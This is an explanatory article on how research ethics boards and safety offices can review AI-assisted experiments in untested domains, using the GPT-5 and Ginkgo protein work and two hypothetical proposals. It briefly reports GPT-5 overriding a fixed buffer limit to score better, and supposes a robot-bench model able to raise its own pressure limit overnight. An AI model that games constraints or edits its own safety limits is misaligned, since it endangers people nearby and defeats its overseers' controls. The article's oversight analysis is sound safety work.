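# Safety review of AI-assisted experiments in fields where the AI has not been validated

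## Ethics boards, AI-assisted experiments and what "untested" means

An ethics board is any committee whose approval an experiment needs on grounds of safety or ethics. Universities, hospitals and companies have several kinds, which developed to review experiments that people planned and ran themselves. The boards now also receive proposals for AI-assisted experiments, in which the output of an AI system affects what happens to people, animals, organisms or materials. In May 2026, for example, the University of Michigan, which published *AI Use in Human Research Studies*, added questions about AI to its application form for research on people. Often the AI system has a good record in a neighbouring field but none in the field of the experiment, and the board has to decide how much weight to give that record.

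### The boards and their powers

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) protects people who take part in research. Elsewhere, this kind of committee is usually called a research ethics committee. Its members weigh the risks to participants against the study's possible benefits to future patients and society. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues point out in *Ethics Review of AI research* (2025) that to do this, members must understand the researchers' methods well enough to foresee what could go wrong.

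An IRB can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. Kutztown University's *Review of Research* sets out these powers in the federal wording, and the separate rule for Food and Drug Administration research, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), grants the same three. Under eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, the board can also stop a study it has approved if researchers depart from its requirements or if the research "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects". Because the harm only has to be "associated" with the research, the board does not have to prove first that the AI caused it, rather than the illness or a nurse's mistake.

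Institutional animal care and use committees (IACUCs) protect animals from avoidable pain and distress. eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* requires at least three members, including a veterinarian and someone with no other tie to the institution. The committee must inspect the animal facilities every six months. It can approve work, require modifications or withhold approval, and no official of the institution may approve work that the committee has not. Its power to suspend work is narrower than an IRB's, because it can do so only if the work no longer matches the description it approved, and only by a majority vote at a meeting with a quorum. If an application describes its AI loosely, the committee therefore has little to hold the researcher to. The rule also bars the committee, with limited exceptions, from prescribing research methods, so its questions about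 an AI have to relate to the animals' welfare.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) protects laboratory staff and the public from biological hazards. According to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), IBCs currently oversee nearly all research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that someone has recombined or made artificially) and ensure that it follows NIH guidelines. Many such experiments cannot begin without the committee's approval. NIH released a draft replacement for the guidelines on 19 August 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The draft would cover known or potential biohazards more broadly, including toxins, prions and natural agents that cause human disease (NIH, *Draft Policy Table of Changes*, 2026). NIH also aims to make IBCs and the other two kinds of committee more consistent, and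 plans a final policy for autumn 2026, according to its slides for the same initiative (2026).

### What the AI does in the experiment

An AI system can take four roles in an experiment, and one system may hold several at once.

- It can advise a person, who remains free to ignore it, as when a program suggests a dose and a doctor decides.
- It can design the protocol, the written plan of materials, quantities and timings.
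- It can choose the next step from the results so far, in which case no document that the board reads beforehand contains the later course of the experiment.
- It can operate equipment, so that a line of text becomes pumped liquid or heat.

The more of these roles a system holds, the fewer people stand between an error and its effect.

A product's name is a poor guide to the AI's role in an experiment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts whole systems into assistants under close human direction, agentic systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer, self-driving laboratories that select and run physical experiments within a set domain, and "AI Scientists" that also form and revise hypotheses. He notes that the classes overlap. These labels also don't determine how much harm a system can do, since an "assistant" that drafts a surgical protocol can do more harm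 than a self-driving laboratory that mixes pigments.

Of the roles AI can play in an experiment, protocol design is the easiest for boards to miss. The Michigan guidance explicitly excludes a study team's use of AI for "protocol development", which it groups with meeting notes and summaries. That is sensible when the AI only edits a protocol's wording. But if the AI chose the doses, its output affects participants as surely as if it had advised their doctor.

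A case from early 2026 shows how people and a model can divide the roles. OpenAI connected GPT-5, a language model released the previous August, to the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the process in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 wrote 78 recipes for each 384-well plate, with four copies of each recipe. A program checked the designs against fixed rules on reagents, volumes and controls, and rejected those the laboratory could not carry out. Ginkgo's software turned the approved designs into instructions for robots, which mixed and incubated the reactions and measured how much protein glowed in each well. GPT-5 then received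 the yields and designed the next batch.

After six rounds in six months, the best recipe made the test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier published work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The preprint repeats that figure in its discussion, but its results section gives 29,527 recipes on 480 plates.

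GPT-5 designed experiments and chose next steps, but it controlled the equipment only indirectly. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that drove the machines, and the checking program kept the model's designs within limits that people had set. People also chose the problem and the measure of success, as Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026) in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round. For that round, the team gave the model internet access, analysis tools and a rival group's preprint on the record it was trying to beat. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can say how much of the gain was due to GPT-5. If an application offered this result as proof of what the model can do, the board would be seeing what the model achieved together with Ginkgo's staff and the tools and materials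 they supplied.

### Validation and context of use

Validation is measured evidence that a tool performs acceptably in a stated context of use. The context of use is the exact task, the population or material, the setting and the degree of human supervision proposed for the tool. If any of these changes, the old evidence may no longer apply. An untested domain is a context of use in which nobody has adequately validated the tool, although it may work very well there.

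The Ginkgo data show how small a change in conditions can alter results, although they concern recipes and not the model itself. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in 2-millilitre tubes. The same mixture yielded 0.66 in a 96-well plate and 0.29 in a 384-well plate, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid. Of the six top recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes produced the least protein in the small wells, so the vessel changed the ranking as well as the yields. The team also tried one recipe, tuned on the green fluorescent test protein, on twelve other proteins, and six were produced in amounts visible on a standard gel. OpenAI accordingly limits its claim to one protein and one synthesis system.

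The same reasoning applies to research on people, where the stakes are higher. The University of Michigan expects a protocol to explain how researchers will validate AI outputs "for the study population and purpose", and whether the system may perform differently across populations. Performance can also vary with the equipment. A program that reads scans well from one manufacturer's machine may do worse on another's, because the images differ in ways a radiologist hardly notices.

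The task can also shift, without anyone mentioning it, from one the AI has been shown to do to one it hasn't. Evidence that a system can run furnaces overnight, for example, does not show that it can identify the materials they produce. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots grind, bake and X-ray powders through the night while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts how the laboratory reported in a 2023 *Nature* paper that it had autonomously made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. A correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

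### Fine-tuned, locked and adaptive models

Many of these tools began as general models. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adapts the model to one field by continuing the training on a smaller body of data from that field, which shifts the weights towards the field's vocabulary, formats and typical answers.

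An adapted model's answers may not show when a question falls outside its fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned only on adult doses can answer a question about a four-year-old with a number in the same format and just as fluently. Training a model for skill in a field is also different from domain safety work, which means training, testing and safeguards aimed at that field's particular hazards. A team can easily train for skill without ever considering domain safety work.

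Boards also need to know whether the model will change during the study. A locked model keeps the same version, weights and instructions throughout, so the test results in the application describe the model that participants will encounter. An adaptive model changes as the study proceeds, for instance by retraining on each week's results, so the application describes only an earlier version. The drawback of locking is that the model will keep repeating an error that an adaptive one might have learned to avoid.

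The two are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Even if GPT-5's weights never changed during the Ginkgo work, the team gave it a web browser, a computer and new papers partway through, and its designs improved, so by the definition above it was not locked. A model on a company's servers can change whenever the company updates it. A locked model can also lose accuracy when the patients, reagents or instruments around it change, which is usually called drift. Participants in the Oxford workshop that Kerasidou and colleagues report on also worried that the best AI technique for a study might change between the committee's decision and the start of work.

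### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar accidents come from wrong output. In the Ginkgo work, GPT-5 wrote code that used the wrong factor to convert nanolitres to microlitres, and every well on one plate received only glucose and ribose. The automatic check passed the design, the robots ran it, and no protein appeared. Smith and colleagues found two flawed plates among 480, less than 1 per cent. That is the error rate of the model and the check combined, since the team expected some designs to fail the check and generated twice as many as it needed. The importance of an error rate also depends on how much harm an error can do. This one wasted a plate, but the same unit error in a sedative dose could stop a child's breathing.

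Misuse is a different problem, in which the tool does what its user wants but the user wants something harmful. That user might be an applicant, a colleague with a login or an outsider who obtains a copy of the model. Accuracy makes misuse more dangerous, because a model that plans syntheses reliably is more useful to a poisoner than one that makes mistakes. OpenAI itself notes that the protein results may have implications for biosecurity. One common safeguard is refusal, in which the model declines requests it classifies as harmful.

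An AI with access to instruments, a network or a purchasing account may also take actions outside its task that no user asked for or intended. The second flawed Ginkgo plate is a borderline case. The rules fixed one buffer at 2 microlitres per well, but GPT-5 overrode that figure to make room for other reagents, which pushed the reactions over their 20-microlitre limit. This was only a bad design, and the team tightened the check. Still, it got round a constraint in order to score better, which is a small version of what people fear from systems with wider access. King, an enthusiast for automated science, warns that it could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions".

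A board can learn little about one of these harms from evidence about the others. For example, testing whether a model gets doses right doesn't show whether it would refuse malicious requests, or vice versa, however many tests it passes.

### Proposals A and B

Proposal A is hypothetical. A children's hospital wants to enrol 200 children, aged one to twelve, who need sedation for an MRI scan. A language model fine-tuned on adult dosing studies will suggest a dose of sedative based on each child's age, weight, diagnosis and other medicines. An anaesthetist will see the suggestion and decide the dose. The model did well on adult cases kept out of its training, but nobody has tested it on children. Children clear many drugs at different rates from adults, and the difference changes with age, so scaling an adult dose by weight can give the wrong dose. Too much sedative can stop a child's breathing,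 while a child given too little may be frightened, move in the scanner and need a second appointment. The company that built the general model gave it general safety training, and the hospital's team added none specific to sedation or children. The model runs on the company's servers. The applicants intend to keep the version fixed, but the company has not agreed in writing to leave it unchanged.

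Proposal B is hypothetical too. A university chemistry department has a robot bench, with arms, pumps, heaters and small sealed reactors inside a fume hood. The team fine-tuned a general model on 30,000 of its own reaction records, all from work at ordinary pressure. It now wants the model to plan and run hydrogenations under pressure, which those records don't include, in volumes of a few millilitres. Hydrogen ignites easily, and a reaction that heats up faster than the bench can cool it may burst its vessel. The model will write each plan, send it to the robot, read the results and choose the next reaction, and the team will retrain it every week on the new data. A chemist loads the reagents in the afternoon and comes back in the morning. The temperature and pressure limits are set in software that the model can edit, and the bench's computer is online so that the model can search the literature.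 Nobody has checked whether the adapted model still refuses requests for dangerous compounds. The work uses no human participants, animals or biological material, so no IRB, IACUC or IBC has an obvious claim to review it.

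## Which body reviews the experiment, and how closely

The committees described so far divide experiments by whether they involve people, animals or biological hazards. Whether a person or a model plans the work makes almost no difference to which committee reviews it. An AI-assisted experiment may therefore need review by two committees, one, or none. If nothing else about the study looks unusual, an experiment that uses an untested tool can get the lightest review available.

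### Seven questions for research on people

For studies on people in the United States, a reviewer can use the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025). The MRCT Center, a clinical-trials policy group at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, prepared the framework with WCG, a company that runs IRBs for other institutions. The first part has seven questions, ordered so that the reviewer can stop early if a study needs no review.

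1. Is the activity research? US rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A hospital that only wants to improve its own service usually needs no IRB.
2. Does it involve human participants? It does if researchers intervene or interact with living people, or use identifiable information or tissue from them.
3. What is the AI for? If it only helps to administer the study, for instance by transcribing interviews, a separate and shorter part of the framework applies. If it is the intervention, or informs clinical decisions, the reviewer continues.
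4. What do the applicants know about the AI? The protocol should give its origin and show whether the study uses it as its makers intended. If details are missing, the reviewer asks for the tool's stage of development, intended use and validation.
5. Has anyone analysed the AI's risks? If they are more than minimal, the full board must review the study.
6. Is the study exempt? The exemptions cover some research on teaching methods, brief and harmless behavioural interventions, and some reuse of existing data.
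7. Does the research as a whole carry more than minimal risk? If so, the full board reviews it. If not, it may qualify for expedited review, in which one or more experienced members decide without a meeting.

An untested tool is most likely to escape review at the questions of whether the project is research and what the AI is for. A hospital could introduce a dosing model as a quality-improvement project without consulting its IRB, although the children would face the same risk as in a trial. The MRCT Center notes that such a project may count as research if its organisers mean to apply the lessons elsewhere, so a board should ask whether they plan to publish.

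The label "administration" is just as open to interpretation. The framework's examples are data analysis, recruitment and transcription, and it does not say where protocol design belongs. As noted above, the University of Michigan classes protocol development as a clerical use. But a footnote in the framework covers any AI with "a direct influence on the intervention". On that wording, a model that chose the doses in a trial would be covered even if it never ran again after the protocol was finished.

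### Minimal risk when nobody knows the error rate

Under federal rules, a study poses minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the expected harm are no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. A review board can look up both for an established procedure, but when an experiment uses an AI in an untested domain, nobody has measured the probability, though the board can usually estimate the magnitude.

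A board that doesn't know the AI's error rate cannot assume it is low, but it can still ask what the worst plausible output would do and who would catch it in time. The missing rate hardly matters if a wrong output means a badly drawn outline on an old scan. But when an error could stop a child's breathing, the board has no basis for calling the risk minimal until someone shows that such errors are very rare or that staff reliably intercept them.

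The board also has to isolate the risk that the research adds, because the regulations require IRBs to leave out the risks of treatment that participants would receive anyway. In Proposal A, the children need sedation for their scans whether or not the trial goes ahead, so the ordinary dangers of sedation don't count against the study. The added risk is that the model suggests a bad dose and the anaesthetist accepts it. The chance of this may be small, but the harm could be as grave as that of any other overdose, so Proposal A belongs before the full board.

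Because the participants are children, US rules also limit the risk a board can approve. If the research carries more than minimal risk, a board can generally approve it only if the expected benefit to those same children justifies the risk, and if the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good as the alternatives offer. The permitted risk is much lower when the children stand to gain nothing themselves. The alternative here is ordinary care, in which an anaesthetist chooses the dose without the model. The applicants therefore have to explain what a child in the trial gains over ordinary care, and showing that the model did well on adults is not enough.

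### When the AI is a medical device

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device under US law, even if it runs on an ordinary computer. Decision-support software falls outside that category only if it meets all four criteria that the MRCT Center lists from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance. It must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments, it must work with medical information about a patient, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

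The model in Proposal A probably meets the first three, since it is never given the MRI images and only provides advice to the anaesthetist. Independent review is harder to satisfy, because the reasons a language model prints beside its dose may not reflect how it arrived at the number, and the studies behind its fine-tuning were on adults. An anaesthetist could check the dose against her own knowledge, but she could not check the model's basis for it. The board should treat the model as a device unless the FDA tells the applicants otherwise.

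Researchers normally need an investigational device exemption (IDE) to test an unapproved device on people. If the device poses a significant risk, the FDA must approve the exemption and the IRB must approve the study. Otherwise, researchers need only the IRB's approval and have fewer duties. The applicants judge the risk first, and the IRB may disagree with them. If the IRB accepts a judgment of "not significant" without discussion, it removes the FDA from the process, perhaps unintentionally. A tool that proposes sedative doses for one-year-olds seems to pose a significant risk.

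### What an IRB has to leave out

Once a study reaches an IRB, the board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), which sets this test, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy.

For AI-assisted experiments, the restriction covers many possible consequences. If Proposal A succeeds, clinics without an anaesthetist might adopt the model and use it badly, somebody might use it to work out a lethal dose of sedative, or manufacturers might cite the trial to sell a version for newborns. An IRB is not supposed to treat any of these as a risk of the research, however likely it thinks they are. Harm to bystanders falls outside the test for a different reason, since the test concerns risks to the people being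 studied.

The restriction does not depend on how soon a harm appears. An injury to a participant that shows up ten years later still counts, because the research caused it directly. Leaks of participants' records through the trained model also count, as do changes an AI agent makes to a patient's chart during the study.

There is a good case for the rule. Without it, a committee could block a study of drug policy or policing because its members disliked where the findings might lead, and IRB members have no special skill at predicting the effects of research. But a board may count the value of new knowledge in a study's favour while being barred from counting the damage that knowledge could do. *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, published on the blog of PRIM&R, a US association for research-ethics staff, suggests it may be time to revisit a framework that asks boards to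 ignore harms to society or to particular groups.

The most serious dangers in Proposal A are to the children in the trial, so the rule leaves the IRB free to address them. The rule mostly excludes misuse from the IRB's review, but it limits only the IRB, so a university can assign that question to someone else.

### Biological work

NIH's draft biosafety policy is still open for comment and would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text. Until then, institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) work under the existing guidelines, but a committee reviewing a multi-year project should also read the draft, which appears in full in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

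The draft covers laboratory work that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, or the toxins, prions and disease agents mentioned earlier. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply its rules to all such research on its premises, including company-funded work. The draft does not cover deliberate release outside the laboratory, as in a field trial.

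How closely a committee reviews an experiment would depend mainly on the organism. NIH sorts disease agents into four risk groups by their effect on healthy adults and on populations, with group 4 the most dangerous.

- NIH and the full IBC must both approve work on new or animal-borne agents for which no recommended containment level exists.
- The full IBC must approve work with agents in groups 3 and 4, with many genetically modified organisms and with the most dangerous toxins.
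- A single IBC member or a small subgroup may approve lower-risk work, such as experiments on well-characterised cell lines or with natural agents in group 2.

Approval by one member would be new, since NIH does not permit delegated review under the current guidelines.

The draft's definition of a novel agent includes organisms "generated by synthetic biology in conjunction with artificial intelligence", so an organism designed with AI's help may need approval from NIH itself. But these tiers don't depend on whether an AI is running the experiment. A single IBC member could approve a study of a familiar cell line in which an untested model chooses every next step. That member may send the study to the full committee, and a sensible IBC would make that its practice whenever a model selects experiments that no committee member has read.

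The draft would not cover some biology. The cell-free Ginkgo work, for example, would probably not count as research with a biohazard, even though a model designed it.

The most dangerous biology falls under a separate policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces rules based on a list of regulated pathogens with a judgement about what the research might lead to. Research that only might produce such a result can still receive federal funding, but a new independent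 federal body must review it first.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a federal list of concern takes part. But it applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a covered agent, even if the design came from a computer.

That line assumes that somebody writes a proposal between the design and the lab work. In a laboratory where one system designs a sequence in the evening and robots build it overnight, there may be no such interval. The policy does require investigators to keep checking their work against the definition, to halt it immediately if it may qualify, and to tell the funder within 24 hours. In an automated laboratory, they can do this only if a person, or a screening program that people have tested, examines each design before the robots start.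 An IBC should make that check a condition of approval.

The definition is hard to apply to an untested model. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous result if experts would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood". Experts can estimate this likelihood for a written protocol, but doing so is much harder when the model will write the protocol later. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria. These would help, but a committee can't use criteria for pathogens to predict what a model will propose.

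Much of the review system does not exist yet. Counting from the policy's date, the government has until 18 October to set up the federal review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review groups, each with at least five life scientists. Meanwhile, projects that NIH has already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

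### The position in the European Union

Much research falls outside the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Under Article 2 of the text adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research and testing on a system before it reaches the market. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer who tries out a future product on the public cannot avoid the Act simply by calling the trial research.

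Article 60 sets the terms for such tests outside special regulatory schemes. It covers the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as marking exams or screening job applicants. The developer must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. Participants must give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. A test can normally last six months, with one extension of the same length. Boards elsewhere could borrow the reversibility requirement, but it shows the limits of this route for medicine, since nobody can reverse a dose a child has already received.

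Sedative dosing is not on that list of uses. A European hospital with a trial like Proposal A would mainly have to follow medical device law, which requires an ethics committee to review clinical investigations. If the hospital hoped to use the model in ordinary care later, it also could not count on the research exemption, because research would not be the model's sole purpose. A European version of Proposal B fits the exemption well, so the AI Act would add no review.

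The third version of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) is non-binding. It covers AI that produces text, images or code, and holds researchers responsible for what they produce with it. It asks researchers to disclose any substantial use, such as forming hypotheses or interpreting data, but not basic editing. This is a better dividing line than a blanket exclusion for protocol development, and any review board could copy it into its application form.

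The guidelines address researchers, research organisations and funders, but not ethics committees. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026), a practitioner's newsletter article, notes this omission and adds that the guidelines don't explain how a review body should judge whether a proposal meets them. The article recommends a three-stage review framework. A European committee that receives an AI-assisted experiment can therefore consult the guidelines on good conduct, but they don't give it a procedure for reviewing the experiment.

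### Chemistry and materials, where no board may have a claim

Proposal B could burst a pressurised vessel in a building full of students, yet no ethics board has to approve it. Much other work in chemistry, materials science and engineering doesn't need ethics approval either. That was tolerable while a trained chemist planned each reaction and stood near it, because the chemist's judgement provided much of the review. Proposal B removes the chemist overnight without replacing that judgement.

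The laboratory safety office is the obvious candidate. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers whose staff handle hazardous chemicals in laboratories to keep a chemical hygiene plan that identifies which operations need the employer's approval in advance. A university can therefore add "unattended reactions chosen by software" to that list without creating a new committee. However, safety officers usually know much less about language models than about hydrogen, pressure relief and ventilation. Because their job is to prevent accidents, they also may not think to ask whether the model would help someone make a poison.

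An institution could instead broaden the responsibilities of its institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The NIH draft allows this, since an IBC's responsibilities "need not be restricted to research within the scope of the Policy". The committee already has a chair, keeps minutes and is used to rejecting proposals. But its members are mostly biologists, so they would have to bring in a process chemist to assess Proposal B usefully.

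*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a Stanford University review of the risks to society that most research reviews leave out. Researchers must complete it before they can draw on their grant, according to Stanford's *Ethics & Society Review*. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* describes it as coaching, in which faculty colleagues help applicants foresee harms and write down what they will do about them. The review began in 2020 and is separate from the IRB, so the rule about long-range effects does not bind it.

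This kind of review can consider misuse, which a safety office is likely to miss. *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a 2022 paper in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. David Magnus, one of the review's founders, says there that researchers came to the panel wanting to reduce the potential for misuse but "had no idea of what to do". He and his colleagues then wrote guidance for them, with measures such as restricting access to models. The panel evidently found a need that other reviews had not met, and also found that raising concerns is of limited use if nobody can tell applicants how to address them.

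Stanford's review process has weaknesses as a remedy for Proposal B. The review happens before funding arrives, but the AI model on the robot bench will change every week afterwards. A department that funds the work from its own budget might never go through the review. A panel of professors discussing harm to society is also a poor substitute for an engineer who inspects the relief valve.

None of these bodies could properly review Proposal B alone. The safety office should hold the power of approval, because it can inspect the bench and shut it down. It should get written advice from a chemist who has run hydrogenations under pressure, from the information security office about the online computer and the limits that the model can edit, and from a panel like Stanford's about misuse. A small college without such a panel could ask two faculty members from outside the department. The university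 also needs to name the person who decides. Otherwise the safety officer may approve the vessel and the security office may approve the network without anyone considering that the model could raise its own pressure limit overnight.

### The complaint that boards already do too much

Many researchers think that ethics boards already overreach, and that an extra layer of review for AI will further slow a system that is already slow. They have a point. A board's questions take time to answer whether or not they protect anyone, and delay can harm people too. If Proposal A would spare children a failed scan and a second sedation, some children will go through both during each month of waiting. They can also argue that the extra review is inconsistent, because a careless chemist could plan the same hydrogenation without AI and no board would meet to discuss it.

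NIH seems to accept part of this complaint, since it describes its draft as "removing red tape for low-risk research". Chuan Huang, a radiology researcher at Emory University who has reviewed for its IRB since 2016, gives the most useful reply on AI in particular. Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, proposes that a separate layer of review is unnecessary if the AI adds no new issue of privacy, disclosure, safety or effects on individual participants. His slides state that they are not official Emory policy.

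Huang turns the principle into a two-part test. The reviewer asks whether a problem with the AI would affect participants, and then whether it could change anything that the IRB requires or decides. In one of his examples, a fixed model outlines brain tumours on old MRI scans. Its mistakes could spoil the study's findings, but they are mainly a scientific matter because the results don't reach any patient. If a chatbot instead gives participants unscripted advice about a cancer diagnosis, a mistake may lead someone to skip treatment.

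He would also cut questions that boards now ask out of habit. If the university's information security office has approved a service for identifiable patient data, the IRB generally shouldn't repeat the technical review. If the data are credibly anonymous and the outputs don't affect anyone's care, the board generally doesn't need to know which company hosts the model. Cutting these questions gives boards more time for the studies that need it.

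Reviewers have to apply the principle carefully in an untested domain, because they can easily mistake "we know of no new risk" for "there is no new risk". Asking about consequences before likelihood prevents this. Even without validation data, reviewers can see that a wrong tumour outline on a ten-year-old scan will hurt no patient, but a wrong sedative dose might. Huang was also writing about research participants, whereas for a robot bench the people to consider are those who work in the building.

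The comparison with a careless chemist shows that universities have been lax about pressurised hydrogen, which is a reason to involve the safety office in both cases. But the AI can still change the risk. A person plans a few reactions a week and is usually in the room for them. The model in Proposal B could run a series of reactions in one night, choosing each one based on its own interpretation of the last result, with nobody there to notice a smell or a rising gauge.

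### Matching the review to the risk

A board can combine these considerations into tiers. The tiers below are a proposal with no legal force, so they cannot lower what the law requires. A study that puts participants at more than minimal risk still goes to the full IRB, whatever its tier. The tiers apply only when the AI's output affects people, animals, organisms or materials during the experiment, so an analysis of old scans does not need one.

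| Harm if the AI is wrong | Validation in this context of use | AI advises or designs, and a person checks each output | AI chooses steps or runs equipment with no such check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | Adequate | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Minor and reversible | Weak or none | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Serious or irreversible | Adequate | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| Serious or irreversible | Weak or none | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |

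- **Tier 1:** the study's ordinary review, with a short description of the AI and no further questions about it.
- **Tier 2:** one reviewer who knows this kind of experiment reads the evidence on the AI, and can send the study to the full committee.
- **Tier 3:** the full committee, or the safety office with its advisers where no committee exists, discusses the AI and its evidence before deciding.
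- **Tier 4:** the same review as Tier 3, with the presumption that the AI may not run unchecked at the start, however good the rest of the application is.

The table gives more weight to the severity of harm than to the lack of validation. An experiment with an untested model stays in the lower tiers if the worst it can do is waste reagents. The Ginkgo experiment, which made a fluorescent protein, would have gone in Tier 2 because GPT-5 had no record at that task when the work began and a program, rather than a person, checked its designs. Few people would want a full committee to review it.

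Two of the judgements are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. What counts as "reversible" depends on who is present, since an anaesthetist can support a child's breathing within seconds but a night porter can't. A person who approves two hundred outputs a day without reading them is not checking each one, so a board should put that study in the right-hand column. The table also doesn't cover misuse. A model whose every error is harmless could still help someone poison people, so the reviewer has to ask about misuse separately in every tier.

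Proposal A goes to the full IRB of the children's hospital. The IRB has to settle the device question before it votes, because an FDA application may change both the protocol and the timetable. The trial doesn't need IBC review, since a sedative is not a biohazard. It falls in Tier 3 because the possible harm is serious and nobody has validated the model in children, but an anaesthetist decides every dose. If the hospital later wanted the model to set an infusion pump directly, the trial would move to Tier 4.

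The university's laboratory safety office reviews Proposal B, with advice on chemistry, computer security and misuse. The proposal starts in Tier 4, but the department could move it to Tier 3 by having a chemist read each plan before the robot receives it and stay while the reaction runs. Pressure and temperature limits in hardware that the model cannot edit would reduce the danger further, but they would not replace the chemist, because nobody has tested them on this class of reaction.

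## What the application must say about the AI and its hazards

The board has little besides the application to consult about an AI in an untested domain, so it probably won't discover what the application leaves out. Applications should be longer for higher tiers. A paragraph is enough for Tier 1, but a study in Tier 3 or 4 needs everything described below.

### Describing the system

Huang, the Emory reviewer, asks study teams to make six things explicit.

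1. Model and task: the model's name, provider and version, and what it does in the study.
2. Hosting: where the model runs and who operates the computers.
3. Changes: whether anything about the model will change, and how.
4. Data flow: what information about participants enters or leaves the system, and whether the model only processes it or also trains on it.
5. Outputs: who receives them, and whether they affect anyone's eligibility, monitoring or treatment.
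6. Protections: access controls, human oversight, and what happens to the model after the study.

His one-slide sample answer describes a model based on GPT-5.5 that a team fine-tunes once, on identifiable clinical notes, to estimate patients' risk of Alzheimer's disease. The team locks the version, weights and prompt before the analysis, runs the model on the institution's own server and shows the scores only to the researchers.

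That is enough for a study in which no score affects a patient's care. But if the applicants in Proposal A answered the same six items just as fully, the board would learn the version number and the anaesthetist's role without learning that nobody has tested the model on children. None of the six items covers the system's record. In an untested domain, the file needs a seventh item stating which tests the model has passed, on whom or what, and how those conditions differ from the proposed ones.

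Applicants should take particular care to describe how the AI could change during the study. Huang separates four cases: a model that stays fixed, a change to its prompt or tools, a further round of fine-tuning, and continuous learning during the study. The AI page of the University of Michigan's application form, *Standard Study Information* (2026), covers changes only with a yes-or-no question about whether the system is "adaptive". The applicants in Proposal A could truthfully answer no, and the board would not learn that the company can still replace the model.

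### What the university forms ask

The few remaining questions on the Michigan page cover which AI technology the study uses, where it comes from and whether the university has approved it for data of that sensitivity. Applicants who tick "supporting tasks", which again include protocol writing, do not see these questions. Everyone else gets a reminder to describe the AI fully in the protocol, so a board that reads only the form will miss most of the important information about the AI.

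The University of Washington's *SUPPLEMENT Artificial Intelligence* is much more thorough, with 26 questions. It applies to studies led by the medical school that recruit the university's patients or use its medical data. Applicants fill in different parts depending on whether they are exploring data, testing a model away from patient care or using it in care. For use in care, the form asks what harm the model could do and how the team will monitor it. It suggests naming the staff who will step in and specifying which results will trigger an alert.

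Proposal A doesn't fit these stages. Washington reserves the clinical stage for a "tested and validated" system, and a model still in the testing stage must not influence treatment. A model tested on adults could pass as validated if nobody asks which patients it was validated for. One question would expose the problem by asking whether the test data differ from the population the model is for. But the form asks about independent audits and the team's own tests only when the AI helps to administer the research, so a transcription program gets more direct questions about its test record than a dosing model does.

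NC State's *Supplemental AI Form* (2025) asks whether an AI will "inform" decisions, by supporting a person who makes them, or "drive" them, by deciding independently. Other boards could copy this distinction. For medical uses, applicants must also say what reliable non-AI process will run alongside the AI as a check. The questions about training data, including whether the data are representative, apply only to tools that someone has modified or built for the purpose. Applicants who use an unmodified commercial model skip these questions, even when the study population is new to the model.

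Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) describes a pilot form that prompts researchers to explain risks such as bias and hallucination (fluent but false output) and to describe how participants will learn that the study uses AI.

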